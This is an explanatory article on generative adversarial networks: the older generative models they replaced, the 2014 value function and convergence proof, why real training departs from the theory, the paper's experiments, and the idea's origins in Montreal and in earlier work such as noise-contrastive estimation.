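# Generative adversarial networks: origins, unstable training, and the effects of rapid adoption

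## What was hard about generating images before 2014?

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning method that trains two neural networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into samples such as images, and the discriminator learns to tell those samples from real data. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method, which spread through machine learning within about three years. Diffusion models, which remove noise from a picture step by step, later took its place for making images. GANs appealed to researchers in 2014 largely because they avoided difficulties in older methods, so this section starts with those methods and the probability theory behind them.

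### Distributions, samples and noise

MNIST is a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. If every pixel is either black or white, there are 2^784 possible pictures of that size, roughly 10^236, and almost all of them look like static. A *data distribution* gives every possible picture a probability, which is relatively high for a plausible seven and practically zero for static. Nobody can write this distribution down, so researchers work from *samples*, which are individual pictures drawn from it. A training set is a collection of samples. A region where the probability concentrates is a *mode* (the sevens form one, the zeros another). The *support* of a distribution is the set of points to which it gives any probability.

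In *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, Goodfellow (2016) uses *generative model* to mean any model that takes samples and learns to represent an estimate of the distribution behind them. Some generative models return a probability for any given image, some can only produce new samples, and some do both. Goodfellow concedes that images are already plentiful, but points to tasks that require generating new ones, such as adding detail to a low-resolution photograph or predicting the next frame of a video. These tasks have many right answers. A network that minimises the average squared error will output something close to the mean of those answers, and the mean of many sharp images is blurry. In Goodfellow's video example, which shows a moving computer-rendered head, the averaging made the ears practically vanish.

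A computer needs a source of variety to produce a different picture each time. The usual source is a *latent noise vector* z, a list of random numbers drawn from a simple distribution such as the Gaussian (bell curve). A function G turns the list into a picture, x = G(z). Each z always gives the same picture, and drawing z at random gives a distribution of pictures. In *How Generative Models Generate*, Chen (2026) calls this direct generation because one pass through the function produces a complete picture. The hard part is finding a G whose pictures have the same distribution as the data.

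### How a network learns

G is normally a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers called weights. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums. Training needs a *loss*, a single number that is large when the output is bad. *Gradient descent* uses the rate at which the loss changes with each weight to move every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. *Backpropagation* computes all these rates in one pass from the output back to the input.

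A network with two weights is enough to show this. It multiplies an input of 1 by a first weight of 2, then by a second weight of 3, and outputs 6. If the right answer was 5, the squared error is 1. Working backwards, the error rises at a rate of 2 for each unit of output. The output rises by 2 for each unit of the second weight and by 3 for each unit of the first, so the error's slope is 4 for the second weight and 6 for the first. Subtracting a hundredth of each slope from its weight changes the second weight to 2.96 and the first to 1.94, which lowers the output to 5.74 and the error to 0.55. Real networks do this with millions or even billions of weights, using a small random batch of examples at each step. A weight whose slope is zero doesn't change, however bad the output is. If another network produced the input, the backward sweep can continue into that network.

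By early 2014 this method already worked very well for classifiers, which map an image to a label, but Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that deep generative models had made less of an impact. A classifier's loss is easy to define because people have labelled the training images, whereas it is much less obvious how to score a generated image of the digit seven.

### Likelihood and the two directions of error

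The traditional training method is *maximum likelihood*. The *likelihood* is the probability that the model gives to the training data, and training searches for the weights that maximize it. The probabilities of separate examples multiply, so in practice one adds their logarithms. The model cannot give everything a high probability because the total must be 1, so raising the probability of some images lowers the probability of others.

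Maximising likelihood is the same thing as minimising a particular measure of difference between the data and the model, the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*. For two distributions p and q it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

KL(p‖q) is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. The divergence is not symmetric. Each term is weighted by p(x), so it depends on how p and q compare where p puts its probability. Maximum likelihood minimises KL(data‖model).

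Suppose the data have two modes, left and right, with 49.5% of the probability in each and 1% in the gap between them. Now compare two imperfect models. The broad one is a single hump that reaches both modes and so puts most of its probability in the gap. The narrow one covers the left mode and nearly ignores the right. (Logarithms here are natural ones, and the unit is the nat.)

| Model | Left | Gap | Right | KL(data‖model) | KL(model‖data) | Jensen-Shannon |
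|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.86 | 2.09 | 0.25 |
| Narrow | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

KL(data‖model) is lower for the broad model because it heavily penalises missed modes. If the narrow model gave the right-hand mode a probability of exactly zero, this divergence would be infinite. KL(model‖data) is lower for the narrow model because it heavily penalises implausible samples, which the broad model produces often, and adds only a fairly small penalty for missing half of the data.

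The last column is the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, which treats the two distributions alike. It compares each of them with their equal mixture m = (p + q)/2 and averages the results:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m).$$

In this example, the Jensen-Shannon divergence gives the narrow model the better score. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, found the same pattern when they fitted a single bell curve to a mixture of several. Minimizing KL(data‖model) spread the curve over everything, including empty regions, while minimizing Jensen-Shannon placed it on one mode. This is only a tendency, because a broad model with a third of its probability in each place would score 0.11 in the table's last column, which is better than the narrow model's score.

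Jensen-Shannon divergence also has a maximum, log 2 (about 0.69), which it reaches whenever the supports of p and q do not overlap. In that case, m equals p/2 on the support of p and q/2 on the support of q, so every logarithm in the formula is log 2, and so is the total. The value is the same however far apart the two supports are.

### Boltzmann machines and the sum nobody could compute

To maximise likelihood one has to be able to calculate it, or at least its slope. For the Boltzmann machine, an important model in the revival of deep learning after 2006, that was the whole difficulty. Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985), in *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines*, had given a training method for it decades earlier. The machine is a network of units that switch on and off at random. The visible units v stand for pixels and the hidden units h for features of the picture. The weights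 give every joint state an *energy* E, with low energy meaning high probability:

$$p(v)=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_h e^{-E(v,h)},\qquad Z=\sum_v\sum_h e^{-E(v,h)}.$$

The *partition function*, Z, makes the probabilities add up to 1 and is a sum over every combination of picture and hidden state. In a *restricted* Boltzmann machine, which has connections only between visible and hidden units, algebra simplifies the sum over pictures and leaves one term for each hidden state. That can still be too many terms to add up. Salakhutdinov and Murray (2008), in *On the Quantitative Analysis of Deep Belief Networks*, computed Z exactly for MNIST machines with 20 and 25 hidden units; 25 units means about 34 million terms. A more realistic machine with 500 hidden units has about 3 × 10^150 terms, so they had to estimate Z for machines of that size, which took about ten minutes per machine and would have to be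 repeated whenever the weights changed.

Training doesn't require computing Z itself. Hinton (2007), in *Boltzmann Machines*, explains that the slope for a connection is how often its two units are on together when real data drive the machine, minus how often they are on together when it runs freely. The second measurement needs fair samples from the model, and those come from a *Markov chain*, a random walk in which each new state depends only on the current one. The usual chain, Gibbs sampling, updates units at random given the state of the others, and yields fair samples if run for long enough. Goodfellow notes that there is no clear way to test whether a chain has run long enough, so people often stop too early. To get from the sevens to the zeros, the chain must also cross a stretch of pictures to which the model assigns very low probability. Salakhutdinov, in *Learning Deep Boltzmann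 Machines Using Adaptive MCMC*, writes that the sampler tends to get trapped in one mode, which often makes learning unstable.

The popular shortcut, *contrastive divergence*, starts the chain at a training picture and stops it after a step or so. Salakhutdinov and Murray called the one-step version a rather poor substitute for maximum likelihood. Their machine with 500 hidden units reached an average log-probability of about −126 nats per test image with one-step training and −106 with three steps. When they gradually raised the number of steps to 25, it reached −86, but training took far more computing. The increase from −126 to −86 makes each test image roughly 10^17 times more probable on average.

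Drawing pictures from a finished machine was slow too. Salakhutdinov and Hinton (2009), in *Deep Boltzmann Machines*, stacked several hidden layers and got convincing digits, after running the sampler for 100,000 steps. (Even then, what they printed was each pixel's probability of being on, which looks smoother than an actual sample.)

Another family of models avoids computing Z by generating a picture one pixel at a time, each conditional on the pixels before it. The likelihood is then a product of conditional probabilities, which is easy to compute. But the pixels must be generated in sequence, which takes 784 steps for a digit and 9,216 for a 96 × 96 picture.

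### Variational autoencoders

The variational autoencoder (VAE), the newest competitor in early 2014, kept the latent noise vector z and dropped the Markov chain. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, and Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra (2014), in *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models*, developed it independently within weeks of each other. In a VAE, a network called the decoder turns z into a distribution over pictures. The probability of a picture x is then an average over every z that might have produced it, which is again intractable. Hardly any values of z contribute to this average. When Rezende and colleagues plotted random draws of z for a few digits, very few fell in the region that contributed.

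So a second network, the encoder, looks at x and proposes a distribution q(z|x) of likely values. With its help one can compute a quantity that is never larger than the true log-likelihood:

$$\log p(x)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term is high when the decoder can rebuild x from the values of z that the encoder proposes. The second keeps those values close to the plain noise p(z). Training raises this lower bound by ordinary gradient descent on both networks at once. Backpropagation cannot pass through a random draw, so the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, and the program computes z = μ + σε, where all the randomness is in the separate number ε. To generate a new picture, the program draws z from p(z) and passes it through the decoder once.

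The drawback is that training improves the bound, not the likelihood. The gap between them is the KL divergence from the encoder's proposal to the true distribution of z given x, and it never closes if the encoder is too simple. Goodfellow points out that such a model can learn the wrong distribution even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

VAEs also acquired a reputation for blurry pictures. Kingma and Welling do not discuss blur, and Goodfellow calls the lower sample quality a subjective opinion because there was no good way to measure it. One plausible cause is that, with a common type of decoder, the reconstruction term amounts to squared error, as Chen notes, and squared error favours averages. Goodfellow and many others had at first blamed the direction of the KL divergence, but by 2016 he had dropped that explanation because GANs trained to minimise KL(data‖model) still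 made sharp images.

### The state of the art in early 2014

On MNIST the leading methods had similar scores. Rezende and colleagues compared log-probabilities on test digits, measured in nats, where closer to zero is better. Their best model scored −86.6, a restricted Boltzmann machine about −86.3, the best pixel-by-pixel model −85.1, and a deep belief network (a relative of the Boltzmann machine) about −84.6. A crude mixture model scored −138. The images were tiny. Besides digits, the same paper shows faces of 28 × 20 pixels and grey toy objects of 96 × 96. For colour photographs, Rezende and colleagues cut the 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 images into 8 × 8 patches and modelled those.

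Such scores were also a doubtful guide to image quality. Theis and colleagues consider an excellent model whose samples are replaced with white noise 99 times out of 100. Nearly every sample is now rubbish, yet the log-likelihood of an image falls by at most log 100, or 4.6 nats, while the differences between models on CIFAR-10 images can run to thousands of nats. Conversely, a program that only reproduces stored training images produces perfect pictures but has a terrible likelihood on new ones. Researchers who ranked models by likelihood could therefore steadily improve their scores without their samples looking any better.

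### Games and equilibria

GANs replace the single loss with a game, which two terms from game theory help describe. In a two-player *zero-sum game*, whatever one player gains, the other loses. Matching pennies is a simple example: two people each show a coin, and one wins a penny from the other if the faces match and loses a penny if they differ. A *Nash equilibrium* is a state in which neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. No fixed pair of faces is an equilibrium in matching pennies, because the losing player could win by showing the other face. The equilibrium is for both players to choose heads or tails at random with even odds.

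When the players are neural networks, a strategy is a setting of the weights. Each network's loss depends on both sets of weights, but gradient descent on that loss can change only the network's own. An equilibrium is a pair of settings at which each loss is at a minimum with respect to its own network's weights. In practice this is a local minimum, which no small change to those weights improves. Ordinary training minimizes one fixed loss function, whereas in a GAN every update to one network changes the function that the other is minimizing. GANs avoid the partition function, the Markov chain and the bound, but Goodfellow counts having to find an equilibrium as the new disadvantage that comes in exchange.

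## How does the 2014 framework work, and what was proved?

In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with equal odds. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) used this example in *Generative adversarial networks*, the slides for a workshop talk on their paper, to ask whether they could design a game whose equilibrium forces one player to draw at random from the data distribution. They proposed a zero-sum game between two neural networks.

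### Two networks and one value function

The generator G turns a noise vector z into a picture G(z), much like the decoder of a variational autoencoder. The discriminator D takes a picture x, from either the training set or the generator, and outputs D(x), its estimate of the probability that x is real. Let p_data be the distribution of real pictures, p_z the distribution of the noise, and p_g the distribution of the generator's pictures, which is never calculated.

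A single formula, the value function, scores both networks:

$$V(D,G)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D(x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)\big].$$

E stands for an average, with x drawn from p_data and z from p_z. The first term is the average, over real pictures, of the logarithm of the probability that D gave to the correct label, and the second is the same average over generated pictures. If D gives a real picture a 0.8 probability of being real and a fake one 0.3, the pair contributes log 0.8 + log 0.7, or about −0.58. A discriminator that outputs ½ for everything gets 2 log ½, or −log 4 (about −1.39), and a perfect one gets 0. Training changes D's weights to raise V and G's weights to lower it. When the generator minimises exactly what the discriminator maximises, its loss is called the *minimax loss*.

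Goodfellow notes in his 2016 tutorial that the discriminator's loss is the standard one for a two-class classifier, except that one of the classes comes from a network that keeps changing. The generator G appears only in the second term of V, so its weights can lower V only by raising D(G(z)). To work out how to adjust them, the program computes the gradient of V by backpropagating through the discriminator to the pixels of the generated picture, and from there into the generator. The discriminator's weights stay fixed during this pass. The generator never receives a training picture, so everything it learns about the data comes through these gradients.

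That route requires an output that can change by small amounts, as a pixel's brightness can. An anonymous reviewer of the paper proposed training the system to generate sentences. Goodfellow and colleagues replied that this was an interesting direction but would require extending the framework to discrete variables.

### The training algorithm

Algorithm 1 in the paper alternates between the two networks. The user chooses a batch size n and a number k, and one round goes as follows:

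1. Draw n noise vectors and pass them through G to get n fakes. Draw n real pictures from the training set.
2. Average log D(x) over the real pictures and log(1 − D(G(z))) over the fakes, add the two averages, and move D's weights a small step in the direction that raises the total.
3. Do the first two steps k times in all, leaving G unchanged.
4. Draw n fresh noise vectors, average log(1 − D(G(z))) over them, and move G's weights a small step in the direction that lowers it, leaving D unchanged.

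The program then starts the next round. In the paper's experiments k was 1, which requires the least computation. Ideally the program would train D to its optimum before every change to G, but Goodfellow and colleagues called this computationally prohibitive and said it would lead to overfitting on a finite dataset. (A discriminator with enough weights could memorise the training pictures and reject everything else, including good new digits.) They expected D to stay near its optimum as long as G changed slowly enough. They compared this to a method for training Boltzmann machines in which the Markov chain continues from one weight update to the next instead of restarting each time.

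According to Goodfellow's tutorial, larger values of k did not usually bring a clear improvement in practice, although they would seem closer to the ideal. Goodfellow recommends one step for each network, taken simultaneously.

### What the best discriminator measures

The paper's central result concerns a discriminator that has reached its optimum. Since z affects V only through the picture it produces, the value function can also be written as a sum over pictures (an integral, if pixel values are continuous):

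$$V(D,G)=\sum_x\big[p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x)+p_g(x)\log(1-D(x))\big].$$

Suppose D can take any value at any picture, independently of its values elsewhere. Then one can maximise the sum one picture at a time. For a given picture, let a be its probability under p_data, b its probability under p_g, and y the discriminator's output. The term to maximise is a log y + b log(1 − y), and its slope with respect to y is a/y − b/(1 − y). The slope is positive when y is below a/(a + b) and negative above it, so the maximum is at that point:

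$$D^*(x)=\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)}.$$

Goodfellow adds to this derivation the assumption that both distributions are nonzero everywhere. The discriminator is never trained on a picture that neither distribution produces, so its output for that picture could be anything.

For the optimal discriminator, D/(1 − D) equals p_data/p_g, the ratio of a picture's probability under the real data to its probability under the generator. Both probabilities are unknown, but training an ordinary classifier gives an estimate of their ratio, and so of how much too rare or too common each picture is among the generator's samples. In Goodfellow's account, this estimate replaces the Boltzmann machine's Markov chain and the variational autoencoder's bound. It is still an approximation, and the discriminator can overfit or underfit like any other classifier.

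Substituting the optimal discriminator into V leaves a quantity that depends only on the generator:

$$C(G)=\max_D V(D,G)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)}\right]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}\left[\log\frac{p_g(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)}\right].$$

This is nearly the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let m be the equal mixture (p_data + p_g)/2. The first fraction is then half of p_data/m and the second is half of p_g/m. Each half contributes −log 2, and what remains is a pair of KL divergences:

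$$C(G)=-\log 4+\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,m)+\mathrm{KL}(p_g\,\|\,m)=-\log 4+2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}},p_g).$$

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so C(G) reaches its minimum, −log 4, only when p_g = p_data. The optimal discriminator then outputs ½ for every picture. A generator that minimised C(G) would reproduce the data distribution exactly, without anyone having to compute a likelihood.

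### A case with two outcomes

The formulas are easy to check with only two possible pictures, A and B. Suppose the data contain them equally often, while the generator produces A nine times out of ten.

| Outcome | Data | Generator | Optimal D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5/1.4 = 0.357 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5/0.6 = 0.833 |

The discriminator cannot be sure about either outcome, since both occur in the data and among the fakes. It can only use the fact that an A is more likely to be fake and a B more likely to be real. Its score is

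$$C(G)=0.5\log 0.357+0.5\log 0.833+0.9\log 0.643+0.1\log 0.167\approx-1.183.$$

That is 0.203 above the minimum of −1.386, and half of the difference, 0.102, is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two columns of probabilities.

The generator can lower V by producing B more often, because D is higher for B. If it produces A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and the discriminator adjusts, the divergence falls to 0.051. When both probabilities are 0.5, the divergence is zero and the discriminator outputs ½ for both A and B. Every mixture of A and B then gives the generator the same score. This is a Nash equilibrium, because neither network can gain by changing alone.

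### The convergence theorem

Proposition 2 in the paper covers the separate question of whether training reaches the minimum. By this proposition, p_g converges to p_data if both networks have enough capacity, the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step, and each update to p_g then improves the criterion C.

The proof relies on C being *convex*, or bowl-shaped. For any fixed discriminator, V is a linear function of the probabilities in p_g, because each is multiplied by log(1 − D(x)). C is the maximum of these linear functions at each point, and the maximum of a set of linear functions is always convex. A convex function has no false minima where descent could get stuck, so sufficiently small downhill steps lead to the bottom, which is at p_g = p_data by the earlier result. The slope of C is also the slope of V with the discriminator held at its optimum, so Algorithm 1 can treat D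 as fixed when computing the generator's step.

One reviewer questioned whether improving the criterion at each step was enough, since the improvements might shrink so fast that even infinitely many of them would not reach the optimum. Goodfellow and colleagues answered with standard conditions on the step size. It must either stay below a limit that depends on the function's curvature or, if the slopes are estimated from random batches, decrease in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps.

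Another reviewer made the more serious objection that the result "says nothing about realistic situations", because the problem is not convex in the networks' weights, even when the networks have plenty of capacity. The reviewer knew of no good model for which it would be. The authors agreed about the weights. Their proof was in *function space*, where one adjusts the distributions and the discriminator's outputs directly, and was meant to show that the criterion was sensible.

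### How real training departs from the theorem

Goodfellow and colleagues listed three of the theorem's assumptions on a slide: infinite data, infinite model capacity and direct updating of the generator's distribution. The theorem also needs an optimal discriminator at every step, and real training satisfies none of these conditions.

A real generator has a fixed number of weights and can produce only a limited family of distributions. If the data distribution is not in that family, the generator cannot achieve p_g = p_data, so it cannot reach the equilibrium described in the 2014 paper. *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (2020) proves that under certain conditions such a game has no Nash equilibrium. It also gives a case in which an equilibrium exists despite the generator's limited capacity. In its experiments, restrictions on the generator kept the estimated divergence between the data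 and the generated samples from falling to zero.

General theorems about zero-sum games do not fill this gap. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) explains that they typically require a value function that is convex in one player's strategy and concave (an upside-down bowl) in the other's. They also require the strategy sets to be *compact*, which in simple cases means bounded and including their own edges. When the players are networks, the value function generally fails the first requirement. Allowing a broader class of functions might restore the right shape, but the strategy sets would no longer be compact. The 2014 equilibrium does not depend on these theorems because the calculation above finds it directly, but that calculation applies only to the unrestricted game.

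The discriminator is not optimal either. Fully maximising V for a single version of the generator takes tens of thousands of steps, according to Goodfellow's tutorial, and the 2014 experiments took one step per version. The two-outcome example shows why a lagging discriminator matters. If D is frozen at 0.357 for A and 0.833 for B while the generator keeps training, moving probability from A to B always lowers V, so the generator ends up producing only B. V falls from −1.183 to −2.398, a large apparent improvement, but rises to −0.955 once the discriminator has adjusted to the new generator. The Jensen-Shannon divergence has more than doubled, from 0.102 to 0.216, and the generator has lost all its variety.

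In the paper's list of disadvantages, Goodfellow and colleagues warned that "G must not be trained too much without updating D", to avoid "the Helvetica scenario", in which the generator maps too many values of z to the same x and no longer has the diversity to match the data. Researchers now usually call this problem mode collapse. *The Helvetica scenario*, a blog post, traces the original name to the pilot of *Look Around You*, a BBC comedy series from 2002.

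Training also does not update the distribution directly. Proposition 2 treats p_g as a list of probabilities that one can adjust separately, making one picture more likely and another less likely. Gradient descent instead changes the generator's weights, and changing one weight can alter the output for every z. C is convex in the probabilities but generally not in the weights.

In their reply to the reviewers, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this was common. Researchers accept other training criteria as theoretically sound because the data distribution is the best solution, even though actual training is likely to get stuck in a local minimum or on a plateau. But in December of that year, Goodfellow (2014) pointed out in *On distinguishability criteria for estimating generative models* that training which maximises a single smooth function with an upper limit will at least settle somewhere.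 In a GAN, the generator's step lowers V for the current discriminator, and V is never greater than C. Lowering this bound might lower C too, or it might only widen the gap between them, as happened with the frozen discriminator. The networks could then oscillate instead of converging.

Goodfellow thought this might explain why GANs had so far underfitted their training data, but stressed that there was no positive evidence for it. Two years later, the tutorial still reported no theoretical argument that GANs made of deep networks should or should not converge.

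In the original paper, Goodfellow and colleagues claimed a unique solution only in "the space of arbitrary functions" and acknowledged that the networks they used had no theoretical guarantees. They used them anyway because such networks performed very well in practice.

### The loss that the experiments used

The game in the theorems differs in one more way from the one the authors mostly played. At the start of training, the generator's pictures look nothing like the data, so the discriminator soon learns to reject them with great confidence. D(G(z)) is then close to 0, and log(1 − D(G(z))) *saturates*, meaning that it becomes almost flat. As a result, the generator gets very little gradient when it has most to learn.

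Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested training G to maximise log D(G(z)), or equivalently to minimise −log D(G(z)), the *non-saturating loss*. Both this loss and the original one reward the generator for raising D(G(z)), but they differ in how strongly.

The discriminator's last layer computes an unrestricted number a, the *logit*, and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1 with D = 1/(1 + e^(−a)). The slope of the minimax loss with respect to a is −D, and the slope of the non-saturating loss is −(1 − D). When D is 0.01, the minimax slope has a size of 0.01 and the non-saturating slope has a size of 0.99, which is 99 times as steep. These slopes are taken with respect to a because backpropagation passes through the squeezing function, whose own slope, D(1 − D), is nearly zero when D is. Differentiating with respect to D leaves out this factor and gives a minimax slope of about −1,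 which makes the gradient reaching the generator look much larger than it is.

The comparison below shows the size of each loss's slope at different values of D(G(z)). It includes a third loss, −e^a, which Goodfellow derived in the December 2014 paper. When the discriminator is optimal, this loss has the same expected gradient as maximum likelihood.

| D(G(z)) | Minimax | Non-saturating | Maximum likelihood |
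|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 99 |

The maximum-likelihood loss is also flat for obvious fakes, but extremely steep for the few samples that pass as real. An untrained generator produces such samples only by luck, so a handful of them would dominate each batch and make the gradient very noisy. Goodfellow judged the variance too high for practical use. The non-saturating loss is steepest for the samples that the discriminator rejects, which are nearly all samples early in training.

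For any single sample, the minimax and non-saturating losses push the generator's weights in the same direction. Over a batch, they weight the samples differently, so the overall direction can differ. The 2014 paper states that both losses give the same fixed point, but its proofs about Jensen-Shannon divergence and convergence concern the minimax loss. Most of its experiments used the non-saturating loss, under which the game is no longer zero-sum. Goodfellow describes this change as a heuristic, motivated solely by giving each network a strong gradient when it is losing. It remained unclear until 2017 what the generator minimises under the non-saturating loss.

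### The experiments

The authors trained GANs on MNIST, the Toronto Face Database (TFD) and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. They tried two designs on CIFAR-10. One was fully connected, with every unit in a layer linked to every unit in the next. The other had a convolutional discriminator, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, and a generator that roughly reverses that process.

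Measuring the results was awkward because a GAN provides samples but no formula for p_g. The paper lists this as a disadvantage, along with the need to keep the two networks synchronized during training. The authors therefore used a *Parzen-window estimate*. They drew samples from the trained generator, centred a small Gaussian bump on each one, and averaged the bumps to approximate p_g. The score is the average log-density that this approximation gives to test pictures, so higher is better. They chose the width of the bumps on a separate validation set.

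| Model | MNIST | TFD |
|---|---|---|
| Deep belief network | 138 ± 2 | 1909 ± 66 |
| Stacked contractive autoencoder | 121 ± 1.6 | 2110 ± 50 |
| Deep generative stochastic network | 214 ± 1.1 | 1890 ± 29 |
| GAN | 225 ± 2 | 2057 ± 26 |

(These figures are positive, unlike the MNIST scores of around −86 for earlier models, because they are densities for pixels with continuous shades of grey instead of probabilities for black-and-white ones. The two sets of scores are not comparable.)

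The GAN came first on MNIST by 11 nats. On faces it came second, 53 nats behind, a gap about the size of the uncertainty in the two scores. Goodfellow and colleagues showed generated images for CIFAR-10 but reported no score. The scores they did report have limited reliability. They wrote that the scoring method had somewhat high variance and did not work well in high-dimensional spaces, but that they knew of no better one. Even an MNIST digit has 784 dimensions, and later researchers found that the method could rank models wrongly.

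The pictures were at least random draws, not the best of a large number. They were also actual samples, whereas most published pictures from deep generative models at the time showed averages. Beside some of them, the authors printed the nearest training example to show that the generator had not memorised the data. They also took two noise vectors and generated pictures at points along the path between them. These checks are good evidence against plain copying, but they are little help in judging how much of the data's variety the generator has missed, which was the failure the authors had warned about.

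Goodfellow and his colleagues wrote that they "make no claim that these samples are better" than those of existing methods. They claimed only that the samples were at least competitive with those of the better models and showed the framework's potential. Goodfellow told Bauman (2025), in *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs*, that the group had produced the whole paper in about two weeks.

The reviewers were interested but had reservations. One recommended acceptance but called the theory primitive and the experiments "pretty basic". Another thought the paper was perhaps not strong enough yet for the conference, and the third said the training procedure "sounds hard to get right". Goodfellow and colleagues answered the complaint about experiments by listing four recent papers on generative models whose experiments used MNIST, the Toronto faces or similarly modest datasets. Their own experiments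 were comparable and also included CIFAR-10.

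## Where did the idea come from, and how fast did it spread?

In May 2014, Ian Goodfellow had submitted his doctoral thesis at the Université de Montréal and was writing a textbook. He had no paper planned for that year's NIPS, the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS, and the deadline was about two weeks away. At a farewell party in a Montreal bar for him and a colleague who was leaving for DeepMind, some fellow students asked him for programming advice. An argument followed, which Goodfellow described to Bauman in November 2025.

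### The argument about pixels

The students wanted to train a generator by comparing the statistics of its pictures with those of real ones. Their program would check the average brightness, then the correlation between every pair of pixels, then the product of every three pixels. Pairs alone are a weak test of whether a photograph looks real, and the students hoped that triplets would capture more of its structure. A picture of 1,000 pixels, slightly larger than an MNIST digit, has about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triplets. Goodfellow's offhand figure in the interview was a million triplets, which is too low. In an earlier interview, The Batch's *Ian Goodfellow*, he recalled that the method would have needed gigabytes of data per image, when a graphics card had about 1.5 gigabytes of memory.

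Goodfellow suggested letting a second network learn which features to compare. Its last hidden layer would supply perhaps a thousand features, replacing the enormous list of triplets. A generator can match every statistic on a fixed list and still be wrong in ways the list leaves out, but a network that keeps training can pick up the remaining differences. He had already considered using a discriminator to score a speech synthesis contest, but dropped the idea because contestants could have cheated by fitting their systems to that particular discriminator. Making the discriminator part of the training avoided this problem.

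Goodfellow's friends objected that it was "hard enough to train one neural network" without training a second one inside the first one's training loop. He told Bauman that the objection was fair and that the added complexity is a large part of why GANs are no longer the state of the art. The 2014 algorithm limited the computation needed by training the discriminator for only one step per round.

He tried it that night. He already had most of the code, because a classifier from one of his earlier papers could serve as the discriminator. For the generator, he copied the classifier and reversed it, so the only really new code passed the learning signal back from one network to the other. He also copied the classifier's best settings, such as the size of each layer and of each update. Finding good settings often takes dozens of trial runs, but his first run produced recognisable digits.

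The accounts differ in small ways. In MIT Technology Review's *The GANfather* (2018), Goodfellow codes into the early hours, but he told Bauman that he stayed up only an hour. Training took two minutes in one interview and tens of minutes in another. All these versions come from Goodfellow, years after the event, though he says his email outbox still has the message he sent to the lab with the first digits attached.

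Goodfellow himself says the first run was lucky. It showed that the method could work on small black-and-white digits with borrowed settings, but not how often it would fail elsewhere. The result excited him because it had taken a long struggle to get recognisable digits from Boltzmann machines at all. He told The Batch that the results on the more varied CIFAR-10 photographs "looked like crap", but that people who had spent years looking at bad samples could see that these were bad in a new and exciting way.

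When Goodfellow asked the lab who wanted to write a paper, several people volunteered. Frédéric Bastien, who maintained the lab's software library, Theano, rushed to finish a feature the paper needed. Goodfellow worked through one night and told his girlfriend it was worth it because the paper would be bigger than Maxout, his most successful paper until then.

### Noise-contrastive estimation

Goodfellow and his labmates had been working on generative models for years, mostly in the hope that they would help to train classifiers. One method he knew well already trained a classifier to tell data from artificial samples. This was *noise-contrastive estimation*, which Michael Gutmann and Aapo Hyvärinen published in 2010. The artificial samples come from a fixed noise distribution with a known formula, and the classifier has a special form:

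$$D(x)=\frac{p_{\text{model}}(x)}{p_{\text{model}}(x)+p_{\text{noise}}(x)}.$$

The only adjustable part is p_model, so training the classifier also trains a model of the data. Suppose there are two possible pictures, A and B, the noise produces them equally often, and 90% of the real pictures are A. The classifier's best output for A is then 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 0.643, and the formula can give that output only if p_model(A) is 0.9. The method can also learn the normalising constant as one more weight, which avoids the sum that made Boltzmann machines awkward.

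A GAN uses the same value function as noise-contrastive estimation but learns a different part of the system. Goodfellow explains in the 2016 tutorial that noise-contrastive estimation learns a density inside the discriminator and never changes the source of artificial samples, while a GAN learns the source. Maximum likelihood is another version of the same game, in which the density learned by the discriminator is copied after each update and becomes the new source of samples.

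According to the 2014 paper, the older method's classifier needs formulas for both densities and has to backpropagate through them, which rules out a generator that can only produce samples. The noise is also fixed, so once the model has captured a few rough properties of the data, the classifier can reject nearly all the noise and learning slows down. A generator that improves along with the discriminator keeps the classification problem hard.

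### A blog post from 2010

Olli Niemitalo, who was not a neural network researcher, came closer to the GAN in a blog post in the same year. He wanted to fill in missing pixels, such as where a smudge covers part of a lawn. A network that minimises squared error would fill the gap with a flat average green. Niemitalo proposed training a classifier alongside the generator. The classifier would receive original and generated patches in their surroundings and output 1 for an original and 0 for a generated one. The generator would be trained to make the classifier output 1. He hoped that both networks would start out simple and gradually deal with finer features. He had described a version for sound, with a "listener" and a "creator", in an online chat in 2006.

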